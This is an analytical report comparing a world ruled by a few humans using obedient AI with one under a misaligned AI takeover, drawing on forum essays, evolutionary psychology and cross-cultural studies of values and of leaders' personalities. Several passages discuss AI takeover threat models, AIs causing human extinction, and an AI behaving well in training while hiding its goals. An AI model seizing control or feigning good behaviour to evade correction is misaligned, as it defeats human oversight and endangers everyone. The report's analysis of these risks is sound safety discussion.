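# Would shared human nature keep a future ruled by a few people valuable?

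## The argument and the two futures it compares

Very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could bring the whole world under a single lasting authority, and people who study AI risk worry about two ways this might happen. A person or small group might use AI to seize control and never give it up, or an AI system might seize control itself to pursue goals its makers never intended. Several writers, most of them on web forums devoted to AI risk, have asked which would be worse. One common answer appeals to human nature. On this view, even a selfish or brutal ruler is a human being with friends, favourite music and a sense of humour, so a world arranged to suit that ruler would still hold some of what makes life worth living, while a world arranged to suit a machine might hold none of it.

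Until now, rulers have needed soldiers who will fire, officials who will collect taxes and workers who will turn up, and any of these people can refuse. AI able to do all those jobs would remove that check. In this report, an AI is *obedient* if it does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's values are. (Writers often say "aligned", which sounds like "good", but *We're all in this together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an aligned AI is only one that does precisely what its designers meant it to do.) A *ruler* is a person, or one of a very few people, with lasting control over the world through obedient AI. In *Alignment to Evil*, Tetraspace argues that an AI far beyond human ability could steer the world to any narrow target, and that controllers with no commitment to the common good would choose whatever they personally think is a good idea.

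In the other future, a misaligned AI has taken control and no human gets to choose. A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its makers meant to give it. It need not hate anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, expects human extinction on the default path because such an AI could pursue its goals better without people in the way.

### Why intelligence does not fix an AI's goals

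A mind clever enough to take over the world would not necessarily see which worlds are worth having. An imaginary device in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helps explain why. The device is a time machine that carries out a random sequence of actions, checks whether a specified outcome has come about and, if not, resets time and tries another sequence. It steers the world very powerfully without thinking. Soares uses it to argue that such steering does not require consciousness, but it also illustrates that the power to bring about an outcome does not depend on whether the outcome is worth having. The device would work equally well if its builder specified a cure for malaria or a galaxy of gravel.

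The standard example of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximizer. In the version that Soares quotes, a company trains a research AI to be safe and obedient, and the developers fix every fault they can see. The AI still ends up with a criterion that grew out of some signal in its training, perhaps a reward counter on a chip. The arrangement of matter that best satisfies this criterion happens to be a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip, so the AI fills the reachable universe with such molecules. More intelligence would make it better at this but give it no reason to stop.

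The example shows only that this is possible, not that it will happen. How far a real AI would end up from human concerns depends on facts about its training, and people who accept everything in the last two paragraphs still disagree widely about how far that would be.

### The argument in five claims

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gives the clearest statement of the case for the human ruler in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it roughly as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could weigh all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Yudkowsky meant it for humanity as a whole, but Habryka applies it to Putin alone. Habryka writes that Putin has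 friends, and almost certainly people he loves and a sense of beauty that most humans share. He argues that much of the nastiness of autocrats comes from what they must do to stay in power. His best guess is that the vast majority of people, bad actors included, would want a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognisably human ways, even if those beings were the ruler's own copies or descendants.

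Habryka does not think that all minds converge on the same values as they grow wiser. He thinks most animals and most AI systems would end up with values quite far from ours, even if they grew wiser in the same way. That is why he thinks it is much better for someone to win the race for control than for no one to win it.

He assumes the ruler has reflected for a long time, which makes his claim easier to defend than one about Putin as he is today. People also make a simpler version of the argument that leaves out the reflection, and both versions depend on five assumptions.

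1. Nearly all humans share a core of motives and enjoyments, such as love, friendship, beauty, curiosity, play and pleasure. If this is false, learning that a ruler is human tells us very little, and everything hangs on which human it is. The claim can also be true and weak. A *thick* shared core would settle much of what people do with great power, while a *thin* one would supply only broad headings that each culture and each person fills in differently.

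2. People who take power and hold it keep that core. This fails if the climb selects people in whom some of it is missing, or if power wears it away. The first claim could then be true of eight billion people and false of the one who counts.

3. The core would shape enough of the future to matter. A ruler might love a few dozen people dearly and have no wishes at all about other galaxies. In that case the good things exist in one small patch, and the rest could be as empty as it would be under the machine.

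4. A misaligned AI would lack the core. If it had picked up something similar from human writing, the human future would lose its advantage without becoming any worse.

5. The core is the right measure of value. Someone who cares more about justice or liberty, or who thinks the first duty is to prevent suffering, can accept the other four claims and still rank the futures the other way round. So can someone who gives a machine's strange satisfactions the same weight as ours.

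Someone who gave each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, should give all five together about 33 per cent. The claims are surely not independent, since a thick core would also be more likely to survive power and to shape a ruler's larger plans. Even so, a reader can find each claim plausible and doubt the argument as a whole.

### Floor, average and ceiling

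Defenders of the argument assert a *floor*, a level of value below which a future under a human ruler would not fall. They seldom say that a tyrant's future would be splendid, and Habryka admits that his own extrapolated values would suit him better than Putin's. We can't infer from a floor the *ceiling*, which is the best that such a future could be. The floor also differs from the *average*, which is the expected value when every possible outcome is weighted by its probability. The invented numbers below show how the three can differ, with zero standing for an empty universe.

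| Future | Possible outcomes | Floor | Average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 50% worth 10, 50% worth 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Misaligned AI | 70% worth 0, 30% worth 100 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Ruler, with a risk of cruelty | 45% worth 10, 45% worth 30, 10% worth −100 | −100 | 8 | 30 |

In the first two rows, the ruler has the better worst case, but the AI has the higher average because there is a 30 per cent chance that training partly worked and the AI builds something wonderful. Two people who agree on all the numbers can therefore choose differently, one picking the ruler to avoid the worst case and the other picking the AI for its higher average.

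The argument runs into difficulty in the third row. Soares compares futures with an empty universe and uses the word "dystopia" only for those that are worse. A universe of inert molecules has a value of about zero on that scale, and some love and some music aren't enough to make a ruler's future better than that. Suppose a ruler keeps a thousand friends in delight and ten thousand prisoners in misery, and each prisoner's life is as bad as each friend's is good. This future contains every item in the shared core, but its total value is below zero by the equivalent of nine thousand miserable lives.

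Human motives can also produce the prisoners. A commenter on Habryka's post argues that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and rates Putin in control of advanced AI as worse than extinction. Soares raises a more general problem while discussing aliens. Minds whose concerns overlap with ours are more likely to produce the things we care about, including the things we dread, so overlap makes both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. He guesses that it helps on balance. Human rulers' concerns overlap with ours more than any alien's could, so the worry applies more strongly to them.

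Habryka argues that minds engineered for a purpose would mostly not suffer, because suffering evolved for other purposes. His example is that the ideal cow for meat production is a heap of growing fat and muscle cells that feels nothing. This argument applies to a ruler who wants admirers or servants, but not to one who wants the pain to be real. Habryka allows that such people can exist, but thinks they are rare. He adds that revenge is limited by the number of enemies, since a ruler with a thousand enemies can torment a thousand people and would have to create new victims to go further. That seems right, but the good part of the future outweighs the cruelty only if it grows with the available resources while the cruel part stays small. The same commenter doubts this, because a selfish ruler might store up most of those resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small group of people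 around him. Terror and flourishing would then be about the same size.

If cruel rulers are rare but possible, there is no strict floor, only a level that most rulers would clear. Habryka puts his confidence about Putin at above 90 per cent. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, a commenter guesses that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the risk of getting such a person as "god-emperor" is nearer 10 per cent. Nobody has measured any of this, but if the guesses are even roughly right, it matters how far the remaining rulers would fall below that level. In the table, a one-in-ten chance of a cruel ruler cuts the average from 20 to 8, even though the other nine possible rulers are as decent as before.

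### Who holds which view

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, leans toward the opposite view in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (January 2025). He accepts the first claim, that most humans like "happiness, games, love, pleasure, friendships" and that we know much less about what future AIs will value. He also draws a graph in which an AI that seized power would make worse use of the cosmos than a human who did, because possible AI values vary more, which leaves more room for terrible ones.

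He then argues that the graph is misleading. An AI that takes over has failed to learn restraint, but it may still have learned decent aims, and he expects people would recognise those aims. People willing to seize the world are likely to be worse than average, and humans do harm out of sadism and revenge, which an AI with odd goals would have no reason to do. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a revised version, reaches the same conclusion. So Davidson and Habryka agree about the first claim but disagree about the second and the fourth. Davidson's tentative view is shaky because it extrapolates from the kindly manner of current chatbots. He concedes that heavy training on automated tasks might instead produce AIs that care about efficient progress and would waste large parts of the future.

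Some of his first readers thought the same reasons favored human takeover. One said the post left them thinking human takeover would be better in expectation, with a good deal of uncertainty, and noted that the title has only "might". Another complained that people usually ask what it would take for the future to go extremely well, when deciding whether solving alignment is worth the effort requires comparing the average world in which humans control AI with the average world in which AI is in control. A further reply narrowed the comparison to worlds where alignment only just succeeds and worlds where it only just fails, since an AI that narrowly missed alignment would be more likely to keep some human values.

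One commenter in the longer LessWrong thread on Davidson's post defends the floor differently, suggesting that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want involves other people, such as unconditional love or having everyone cower. Even a vile ruler would therefore need other people around. An opponent replies that AIs might make better company than humans, and that Hitler, without practical constraints, might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. The first commenter answers that survivors could still see better times, whereas extinction is final. This is a fair point about ordinary tyrannies, but it relies on things improving after the ruler's control ends, and AI may make that control permanent.

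Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes up the fourth claim in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) by asking what AI successors might be like. In his happy scenario, AIs with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, make art, argue about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. In his grim one, a single-minded optimiser without consciousness turns everything into its product. He expects something in between, and would want to know whether a successor is conscious, whether it consists of distinct individuals, and whether it has art, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal brings some curiosity, since even the optimiser must study physics. A successor might lack music, though, because music looks like a by-product of how human brains happen to work. Alexander also objects to AI replacing humans by force, however impressive the AI, just as he thinks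 a Native American could object to English colonists without being racist. However, his essay compares AI with humanity as a whole and does not defend tyrants.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the fourth claim most firmly. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that a superintelligence built in haste would probably leave galaxies empty and lifeless. They call this a tragedy even by standards that give full weight to alien and artificial minds. In their view, complexity would not redeem such a future. In one of their parables, an AI fills the universe with intricate puppet shows, no two alike, with nobody there to watch them.

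They call a future locked into the values of twenty-first-century humans "outright dystopian", which counts against citing them in support of the floor as well. The same caution applies to Soares's 2022 essay. He guesses that value drops by a large factor from a human future to an alien one, and again from an alien one to a misaligned AI's. But his optimism about humans who never build superintelligence assumes that groups can always leave and try another way of living. Without that freedom he sees "a big chance of falling into a dark attractor and staying there", and a ruler with lasting control of the world could deny that freedom to everyone.

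## How much all humans share: evolution and the evidence across cultures

Nearly everyone has two lungs, a pancreas and ten fingers, although no two people except identical twins have the same genes. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides explained how bodies can be so alike despite these genetic differences, and argued that minds must be alike for the same reason. Their argument is the best scientific reason to expect that a ruler would have the same basic motives as everyone else.

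### Why complex machinery must be nearly universal

An *adaptation* is a feature that spread because it helped its bearers or their relatives reproduce. A simple adaptation may need only one gene. Complex adaptations, such as the womb or (some researchers argue) the capacity for sexual jealousy, have many parts that work only in combination, and building an organ takes hundreds or thousands of genes.

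Sexual reproduction makes it hard to keep such a combination together. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so no child receives either parent's set intact. If half of humanity carried the genes for one design of emotional system and the other half carried those for a completely different one, children with a parent from each half would inherit some parts of each design. Most of these mixtures would fail, like an engine built from two makes of car. The design can survive only if everyone carries all the genes it needs.

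Yudkowsky restates the argument with numbers in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). If an adaptation needs six genes, and one person in ten carries each gene independently of the others, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) has all six. Each gene benefits its carrier only if that person also has the other five, and the chance of that is one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Natural selection therefore does almost nothing to make any of the six more common. The problem gets worse with more genes. If an adaptation needed a hundred genes and 99 per cent of people carried each one, only about 37 per cent of people (0.99¹⁰⁰) would have the full set.

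Complex machinery must therefore build up gene by gene, with each new gene spreading after the ones it depends on have become common. Yudkowsky thinks those earlier genes must first become nearly universal, which is a little too strong. A commenter on the post points out that a new gene can spread when only 20 per cent of people carry the gene it depends on, provided the new gene does no harm on its own. But its spread gives the earlier gene an advantage too, so both should eventually become nearly universal.

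Traits that depend on one gene, or on small contributions from many, can keep varying because they don't need a complete set of genes to work. In Yudkowsky's example, one bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Tooby and Cosmides allow some exceptions to the uniformity of complex traits. Men and women differ in many coordinated ways because a genetic switch on the Y chromosome selects between two programmes of development that everybody carries. Selection can also preserve a mixture of simple variants if each does better when it is rare.

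Tooby and Cosmides found no sign of separate kinds of human with different emotional mechanisms. They compare the chance of lacking the mechanisms for jealousy with the chance of lacking a pancreas. If parental love, friendship and play evolved in the same way, a ruler from any country would almost certainly have the mechanisms for them.

### What the genetic argument leaves open

People can share the same psychological mechanism but differ greatly in how easily it is triggered. Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this by supposing that everyone has a complex mechanism for aggression, but that small genetic differences change its threshold, so some people are born with a "shorter fuse". Compassion could work the same way, in which case people with unusually little empathy would be at the far end of a range.

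So evidence that values are partly heritable does not contradict the genetic argument. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. Having two legs has a heritability of about zero because hardly anyone is born with a different number, even though genes build legs. Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled twin studies covering 17,804 traits in *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (2015) and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Estimates for political values are around 40 per cent, and researchers have also found some heritability in religious and moral attitudes. Twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so these figures leave out any influence a culture has on all its members alike. Two rulers from different cultures could therefore differ by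 more than the studies suggest.

Circumstances also matter. In Tooby and Cosmides's account, a person whose partner never gave cause for suspicion might never feel jealous, despite having the psychological mechanism for it. Lasting circumstances can also change the threshold at which a mechanism is triggered. People know whether they have a large family to call on, or could fight off most attackers, and a well-designed mechanism would take this into account. Nobody's ancestors had permanent control of the world, so we can't simply infer a ruler's thresholds from those of ordinary people.

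We also can't infer from the argument whom a ruler would love. Genes for helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes, spread when the relatives gain more than the helper loses. This should produce strong love for one's own children, but it gives us no particular reason to expect love for children in general, let alone for billions of strangers who might live in other solar systems.

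It is also unclear how many items in the shared core are adaptations. Tooby and Cosmides point out that by-products can be universal too. Bones are white everywhere, but evolution selected them for rigidity, and their whiteness is a side effect. They expect more genetic variation in traits that matter less for survival and reproduction. So if music is a by-product, as Alexander suspects, some people, possibly including a ruler, could be nearly indifferent to it without anything having gone badly wrong.

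*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a 2010 LessWrong post, argues that human psychology varies. It summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a disputed book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have had too little time since leaving Africa to evolve new complex machinery, but argue that minor changes can spread quickly and have large effects. For example, a Russian breeding programme turned wild foxes into friendly ones in forty years. Male wolves work hard to raise their pups, but after only about 15,000 years of domestication, male dogs generally don't.

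The animal cases show that breeding can change temperament, and even remove fatherly care, without building anything new. They are much weaker evidence about people, and for human minds Cochran and Harpending rely heavily on guesses about what past societies would have selected for. Tooby and Cosmides report that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, which makes it hard to believe in wholly different human types. Cochran and Harpending are right that this figure doesn't rule out average differences in a particular trait, but we could learn little about one ruler from such averages. Individuals ordinarily vary enough that we can't judge how kind a ruler is just from knowing that the ruler is human.

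Yudkowsky concedes in the comments on his own post that the argument doesn't apply to human inventions or ideas, because people can change many parts of a design at once. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes but not ideologies, so two rulers with the same emotional capacities could hold elaborate and incompatible doctrines about who deserves love and who deserves to suffer. Another commenter observes that humans may be nearly identical compared with all possible minds and still vary enormously by human standards. The genetic argument is therefore more useful for distinguishing a human from an alien than for predicting what a given human would do.

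### What researchers find in every culture

The best-known catalogue of what humans have in common is *Human Universals* (1991), by the anthropologist Donald Brown. Yudkowsky draws on it to argue that some things are so ordinary that anthropologists barely bother to report them. Nobody would be surprised if a newly contacted tribe told jokes and stories, held weddings, made promises and kept secrets. The argument has some force, but Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, note that Brown's book gives no data and that readers should treat its claims as hypotheses.

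Curry and colleagues studied a narrower question, whether people in different societies regard cooperative behaviour as good. They took 60 societies, chosen to represent six regions of the world, from a large archive of ethnographies. For each society the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, including work by a trained observer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers searched 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and recorded whether people regarded each one as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

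*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by counting words associated with each behaviour by computer. The table shows the share of societies in which each method detected each behaviour as a moral value.

| Behaviour | 60 societies, read by people | Same 60, read by computer | 196 further societies, read by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
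| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity, including revenge | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (for the computer, also generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The computer's figures are mostly too high. For family values, for example, it correctly picked out 110 paragraphs that the human readers had marked and wrongly picked out another 469. Its results are useful mainly because the moral vocabulary in the new societies looks much like that in the original 60. A society may also hold values that the human readers did not find, since they found more values where they had more text to read. They counted fairness only when it settled a dispute, and ignored plenty of praise for sharing. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures,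 warns of missing data and unrepresentative samples in coded archives. Even so, a result of 961 out of 962 is hard to reconcile with the idea that morality varies without limit.

But this result is about approval, and people often approve of things they have little wish to do. Curry and colleagues also could not measure how strongly people held each value or which one they put first when two conflicted. Their impression was that the order varied. Some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, and a duty to take revenge that was overwhelming in one place gave way to keeping the peace in another. How a ruler ranks these values could matter more to the ruler's subjects than which of them the ruler holds.

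The theory behind the study should also worry anyone who uses it to defend the floor. Curry and colleagues think that morals are solutions to problems of cooperation, and they predict that people will give more weight to the kinds of cooperation that benefit them most. A ruler with obedient AI doesn't need anyone to cooperate. Herbert Gintis, an economist commenting on the study, argues that early human groups kept their leaders weak because lethal weapons allowed any man to kill any other, for instance in his sleep, so leaders had to persuade people. If our sense of fairness developed this way, it developed under a threat that obedient AI would remove. Some of the evolved feelings would presumably remain, but the ruler would be under much less pressure to act on them.

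Experiments with money show how widely societies can differ on what a shared value such as fairness requires. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and reported the results in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005). Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among some Amazonian farmers to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga of Peru almost never refused a low offer, while some people in Papua New Guinea turned down offers of more than half. People in every society behaved as if they cared about more than money, and offers tended to be higher where people traded in markets and worked together outside the family.

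People also judge fairness in their own favour. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two psychologists who commented on Curry's study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the earnings by effort, while the other thought it fairer to divide them equally. A ruler would surely have a sense of fairness too, but it would probably favour the ruler.

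The most encouraging evidence comes from research on how people rank their values. In a 1992 study that Curry and colleagues summarise, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked students and teachers in 20 countries to rate 56 values. Benevolence (care for people one knows) mattered more in communal societies, while universalism (concern for everyone) mattered more in societies built on contracts. Schwartz and Anat Bardi then looked for common ground in *Value hierarchies across cultures* (2001), using samples from more than fifty countries. Benevolence, universalism and independence of thought usually ranked near the top, and power ranked at or near the bottom. This would be very good news if a ruler were a random person who had answered sincerely, but most of the respondents were teachers and students describing themselves, and people who rank power last are unlikely to seize control of the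 world.

### Are the universals empty?

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz objected to all such findings in his 1966 essay *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, arguing that a supposed universal tends to be either so general that it tells us almost nothing or specific enough to be interesting but not universal. Every people may have marriage, but Geertz doubted that this tells us as much about human beings as the details of Himalayan polyandry, where one woman has several husbands. Defenders of the floor should take this seriously, because "love", "beauty" and "play" are the sort of words he had in mind. A fair test of his objection is to ask what we could predict about a ruler from the finding alone.

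Music is a good test because there is an unusually large amount of evidence about it. For *Universality and diversity in human song* (2019), Samuel Mehr and colleagues searched the records of more than 300 societies and found music in every one. When they studied 60 societies more closely, they found that songs varied more within societies than between them. Listeners could often tell a foreign lullaby from a foreign dance song. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography*, a later collection of recordings, cites evidence that babies respond to music from unfamiliar cultures. So "music" has more content than Geertz's objection suggests, because certain kinds of song seem to suit certain purposes wherever people live.

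Music also varies a lot across cultures. Cultures differ in whether they prefer consonant sounds to dissonant ones, and even in how readily people match notes an octave apart. *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories* compared 5,242 songs and found that those from Sino-Tibetan societies tend to have more ornament and those from Atlantic-Congo societies tend to have steadier rhythms, with a lot of overlap. Cultures also differ in what they count as music. *Musicality in human vocal communication* explains that the Igbo idea of *nkwa* includes dancing as well as singing and playing instruments, and some scholars prefer to speak of "musics" for this reason.

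A behavior thought to be universal can disappear. Manvir Singh and Kim Hill reported in *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché* (2025) that this people of Paraguay do not dance, and do not sing to their babies. Aché adults do sing, and parents still soothe their children with playful speech and funny faces, so they seem to have lost lullabies while keeping the wish to comfort a baby. If people need to learn lullabies from one another, a ruler who controlled what everyone learned could also cause them to be lost, perhaps without meaning to.

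So we could safely predict that a ruler would have music around, some of it for dancing or ceremonies, and we might add that other people would be in the room. *Group singing is globally dominant and associated with social context* reports that about two-thirds of the songs in each of two worldwide collections involve more than one singer. This lends a little support to the idea, from the discussion of Davidson's post, that even a vile ruler would want company. But a choir of thirty would be enough company, and a choir of machines might be too. The evidence doesn't show whether the ruler would let other people make the music they liked, or whether there would be a million listeners or a trillion.

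Love of family holds up better against Geertz's objection. Curry and colleagues found approval of helping relatives in 47 of their 60 societies and disapproval in none, and evolutionary theory explains why. We could predict that a ruler with children would probably protect them, give them more than other people's children and try to pass power on to them. These predictions are specific, and history strongly supports them. But they concern only a handful of people, and all we learn about everyone else is that they would come second to the ruler's children.

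### The unpleasant universals

Moral concern similarly shrinks with distance. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies to judge various wrongs. People generally condemned an act less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if an important person (in a world with one ruler, the ruler) had said it was acceptable.

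Brown's list of universals also includes dominance and submission, bias in favour of one's own group, and revenge. Many societies regard these as virtues. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and 90 of 168 accepted vengeance by a victim's relatives, with 38 of these treating it as a duty. Loyalty to the local community was moderate or stronger in 77 of 83 cultures. In their own study, they count avenging a dead relative as helping family, and favouring one's own group as helping the group. The 961 favourable judgements therefore include approval of acts that people on the other side of a feud or a border would dread.

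Alfano and colleagues quote an account of the Mapuche of South America that lists "constancy in vengeance" among the virtues, and another of the Pashtun in which murder is the proper response to a serious insult. They also found an exception in the !Kung of southern Africa, who attached no value to fighting, had no duels or tests of strength, and took healers as their heroes. Culture can evidently restrain people's harsher motives, and we should expect that it can restrain the gentler ones too.

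Disgust belongs on this list too. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of the field, criticises the cooperation theory for neglecting purity. In a comment on Curry's study, the psychologist Paul Bloom similarly objects that no culture is indifferent to sexual behaviour such as masturbation, homosexuality and infidelity. Curry and colleagues reply that disgust is a moral matter only when it helps people cooperate, for example by keeping infection away from others, though they admit that sexual morality remains a problem for their theory. Whoever is right, a ruler with strong feelings about other people's purity could make many people miserable while believing that this improved their lives.

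Defenders of the floor include only part of human nature in the shared core, and the genetic argument can't justify leaving out the rest. Tooby and Cosmides's worked examples of universal psychological mechanisms are aggression and jealousy. If their reasoning shows that every ruler has the capacity for tenderness, it shows equally well that every ruler has the capacity for aggression and jealousy.

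A defender could answer that the nasty motives are mostly responses to rivals and threats, so they would fade once a ruler had no rivals left, whereas people enjoy music and friendship in any circumstances. Revenge does require a real or imagined injury, and Tooby and Cosmides expect mechanisms of this kind to respond to the situation. But no survey of cultures can establish what absolute security does to people. The argument also works less well for favouring one's own group, which requires only a belief about who belongs to it, not a threat.

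### How thick the core is

From shared human nature, we can predict a fair amount about a ruler's private life but little about almost anything else. If we knew only that the ruler of the future was human, we could be confident that this person found some things funny, wanted company, liked some kind of music or display, and had probably loved somebody. We could not assume this of a mind picked at random from all possible minds. This is a real advantage for a human ruler over an AI, as long as the AI resembles a random mind more than a human one.

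We can't predict from the shared core how many people the ruler would care about, what would happen to the rest, or whether the ruler would act on affection or resentment when the two conflicted. These things vary widely across the cultures in these studies, and people within one culture differ too. A prediction about how a ruler would treat billions of strangers would have to rest mostly on that ruler's temperament, upbringing and beliefs.

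## Which humans end up ruling, and what narcissism changes

Whoever ends up ruling the world is unlikely to have a typical temperament. Most people would never try to seize that much power, and the few who tried would have to outmanoeuvre one another. An AI that took over would be unusual too, since its makers would have tried to prevent a takeover. In the Forethought essay, Davidson therefore argues that we should compare the humans who would actually seize power with the AIs that would, rather than the average person with the average AI.

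### How selection can reverse the ranking

Davidson expects the average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Developers can watch AIs closely during training and reward good behaviour, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. But his graph shows a wider range of possible values for AIs than for humans, and a line on it marks how bad a mind's values would have to be for it to seize power. The graph has no figures, so the numbers here are invented.

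Suppose we can score everyone's values on one scale, where higher is better and the average human scores 0. Human scores follow a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, so about two-thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. AI scores follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a spread of 3. Any mind that scores below −1 takes over if it can. About 16 per cent of humans and 25 per cent of AIs score that low. Those humans average about −1.5, while those AIs average about −2.8 because their wider curve reaches much further down. So an AI that takes over has worse values, on average, than a human who does, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

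Davidson then corrects the graph, because a takeover is better evidence of weak restraint than of bad aims. Ruling the world would help a person achieve their aims, whether admirable or terrible. Respect for the law, property and other people's freedom stops most people from seizing power, and *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, should stop an AI.

Suppose each mind also has a score for restraint, and the least restrained 16 per cent of humans and 25 per cent of AIs take over. If restraint correlated perfectly with good values, the result would be the same as before, but at a correlation of 0.3, selection would lower each group's average for good values only three-tenths as much.

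| | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average before selection | 0 | 1 |
| Average of those who take over, if bad values decide it | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Average of those who take over, if weak restraint decides it (correlation 0.3) | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The AI is ahead again, but with these spreads the human regains the lead once the correlation rises above about 0.44. The correlation could also differ between humans and AIs. If it is 0.3 for humans and 0.6 for AIs, the averages are −0.5 for humans and −1.3 for AIs. If we swap the two correlations, they are −0.9 for humans and −0.1 for AIs.

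Davidson gives reasons to worry about both correlations. If training failed to make an AI corrigible, it probably also was worse at giving it good values, although he thinks corrigibility may be hard to instil for other reasons. He expects the person who seizes power to be "a pretty self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person". The *dark triad* consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends). Psychologists often add sadism, and they measure all four *dark traits* by degree.

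The result for AI also depends on its head start, meaning a higher starting average than humans have. If AIs began with an average of 0, as humans do, those that took over would average about −1.1 even with the lower correlation. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay argues that we have no evidence of a head start, because an AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were.

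Selecting for weak restraint also leaves the AIs' scores almost as spread out as before. In the last row of the table, about 16 per cent of the AIs that take over score below −3, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the humans. Davidson's correction therefore helps someone who wants the better average, but someone who wants to avoid the worst cases should still choose the human, unless, as Davidson suspects, the human curve has more very bad people at its lower end than a bell curve would.

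Who ends up ruling depends on opportunity as well as willingness. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that if an AI company guards its models badly, the ruler could be whoever can infiltrate a large corporation or the US government. The commenter expects a much better set of candidates if security is good.

### What we know about rulers' personalities

Psychologists usually can't get a head of state to fill in a questionnaire, so they ask people who have studied the leader. In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) used ratings of 157 candidates in 81 national elections, made by more than 1,800 scholars. They separately picked 14 successful right-wing politicians widely described as autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

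| Trait | The 14 "autocrats" | All 143 others | Others on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The gaps are considerable, but they shrink when we compare right-wing autocrats only with other right-wing leaders. The raters leaned slightly to the left and answered only two questions about each trait. The comparison may also be circular, because observers may call a leader autocratic for bullying his opponents, and scholars may rate him as callous for the same reason. All 14 autocrats led countries with competitive elections. Nai and Toros had no data on the rulers of China or North Korea, whose position is closer to that of a permanent ruler.

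Experts can also disagree about a leader they have watched for years. Joly and Hofmans (2023), in *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?*, asked seven Belgian specialists in American politics to rate Trump on a 60-item questionnaire. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the bare minimum. The experts fell short of that minimum on four of five broad traits. They reached 0.71 on the fifth, agreeableness, but they agreed well only about how antagonistic Trump was (0.82) and poorly about his "prosocial orientation", roughly how considerate he was (0.40). For the floor, we would most like to know how much a leader cares about other people, and that is the part of agreeableness the experts agreed about least. Seven raters and one politician are a small test, and averaging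 many ratings, as Nai and Toros did, cancels some of the disagreement.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) used ratings of 42 American presidents, mostly by biographers and other specialists. The average president scored 0.78 standard deviations above the general population on *grandiose narcissism*, the flamboyant and domineering kind, which is higher than roughly 78 per cent of people. Presidents were no different from the general population on *vulnerable narcissism*, which goes with fragile self-esteem and social withdrawal. The raters described each man as he was in the five years before he took office, so the result suggests that narcissists are more likely to become president, rather than that the presidency makes people narcissistic. However, the raters knew how each presidency turned out, which may have biased their ratings.

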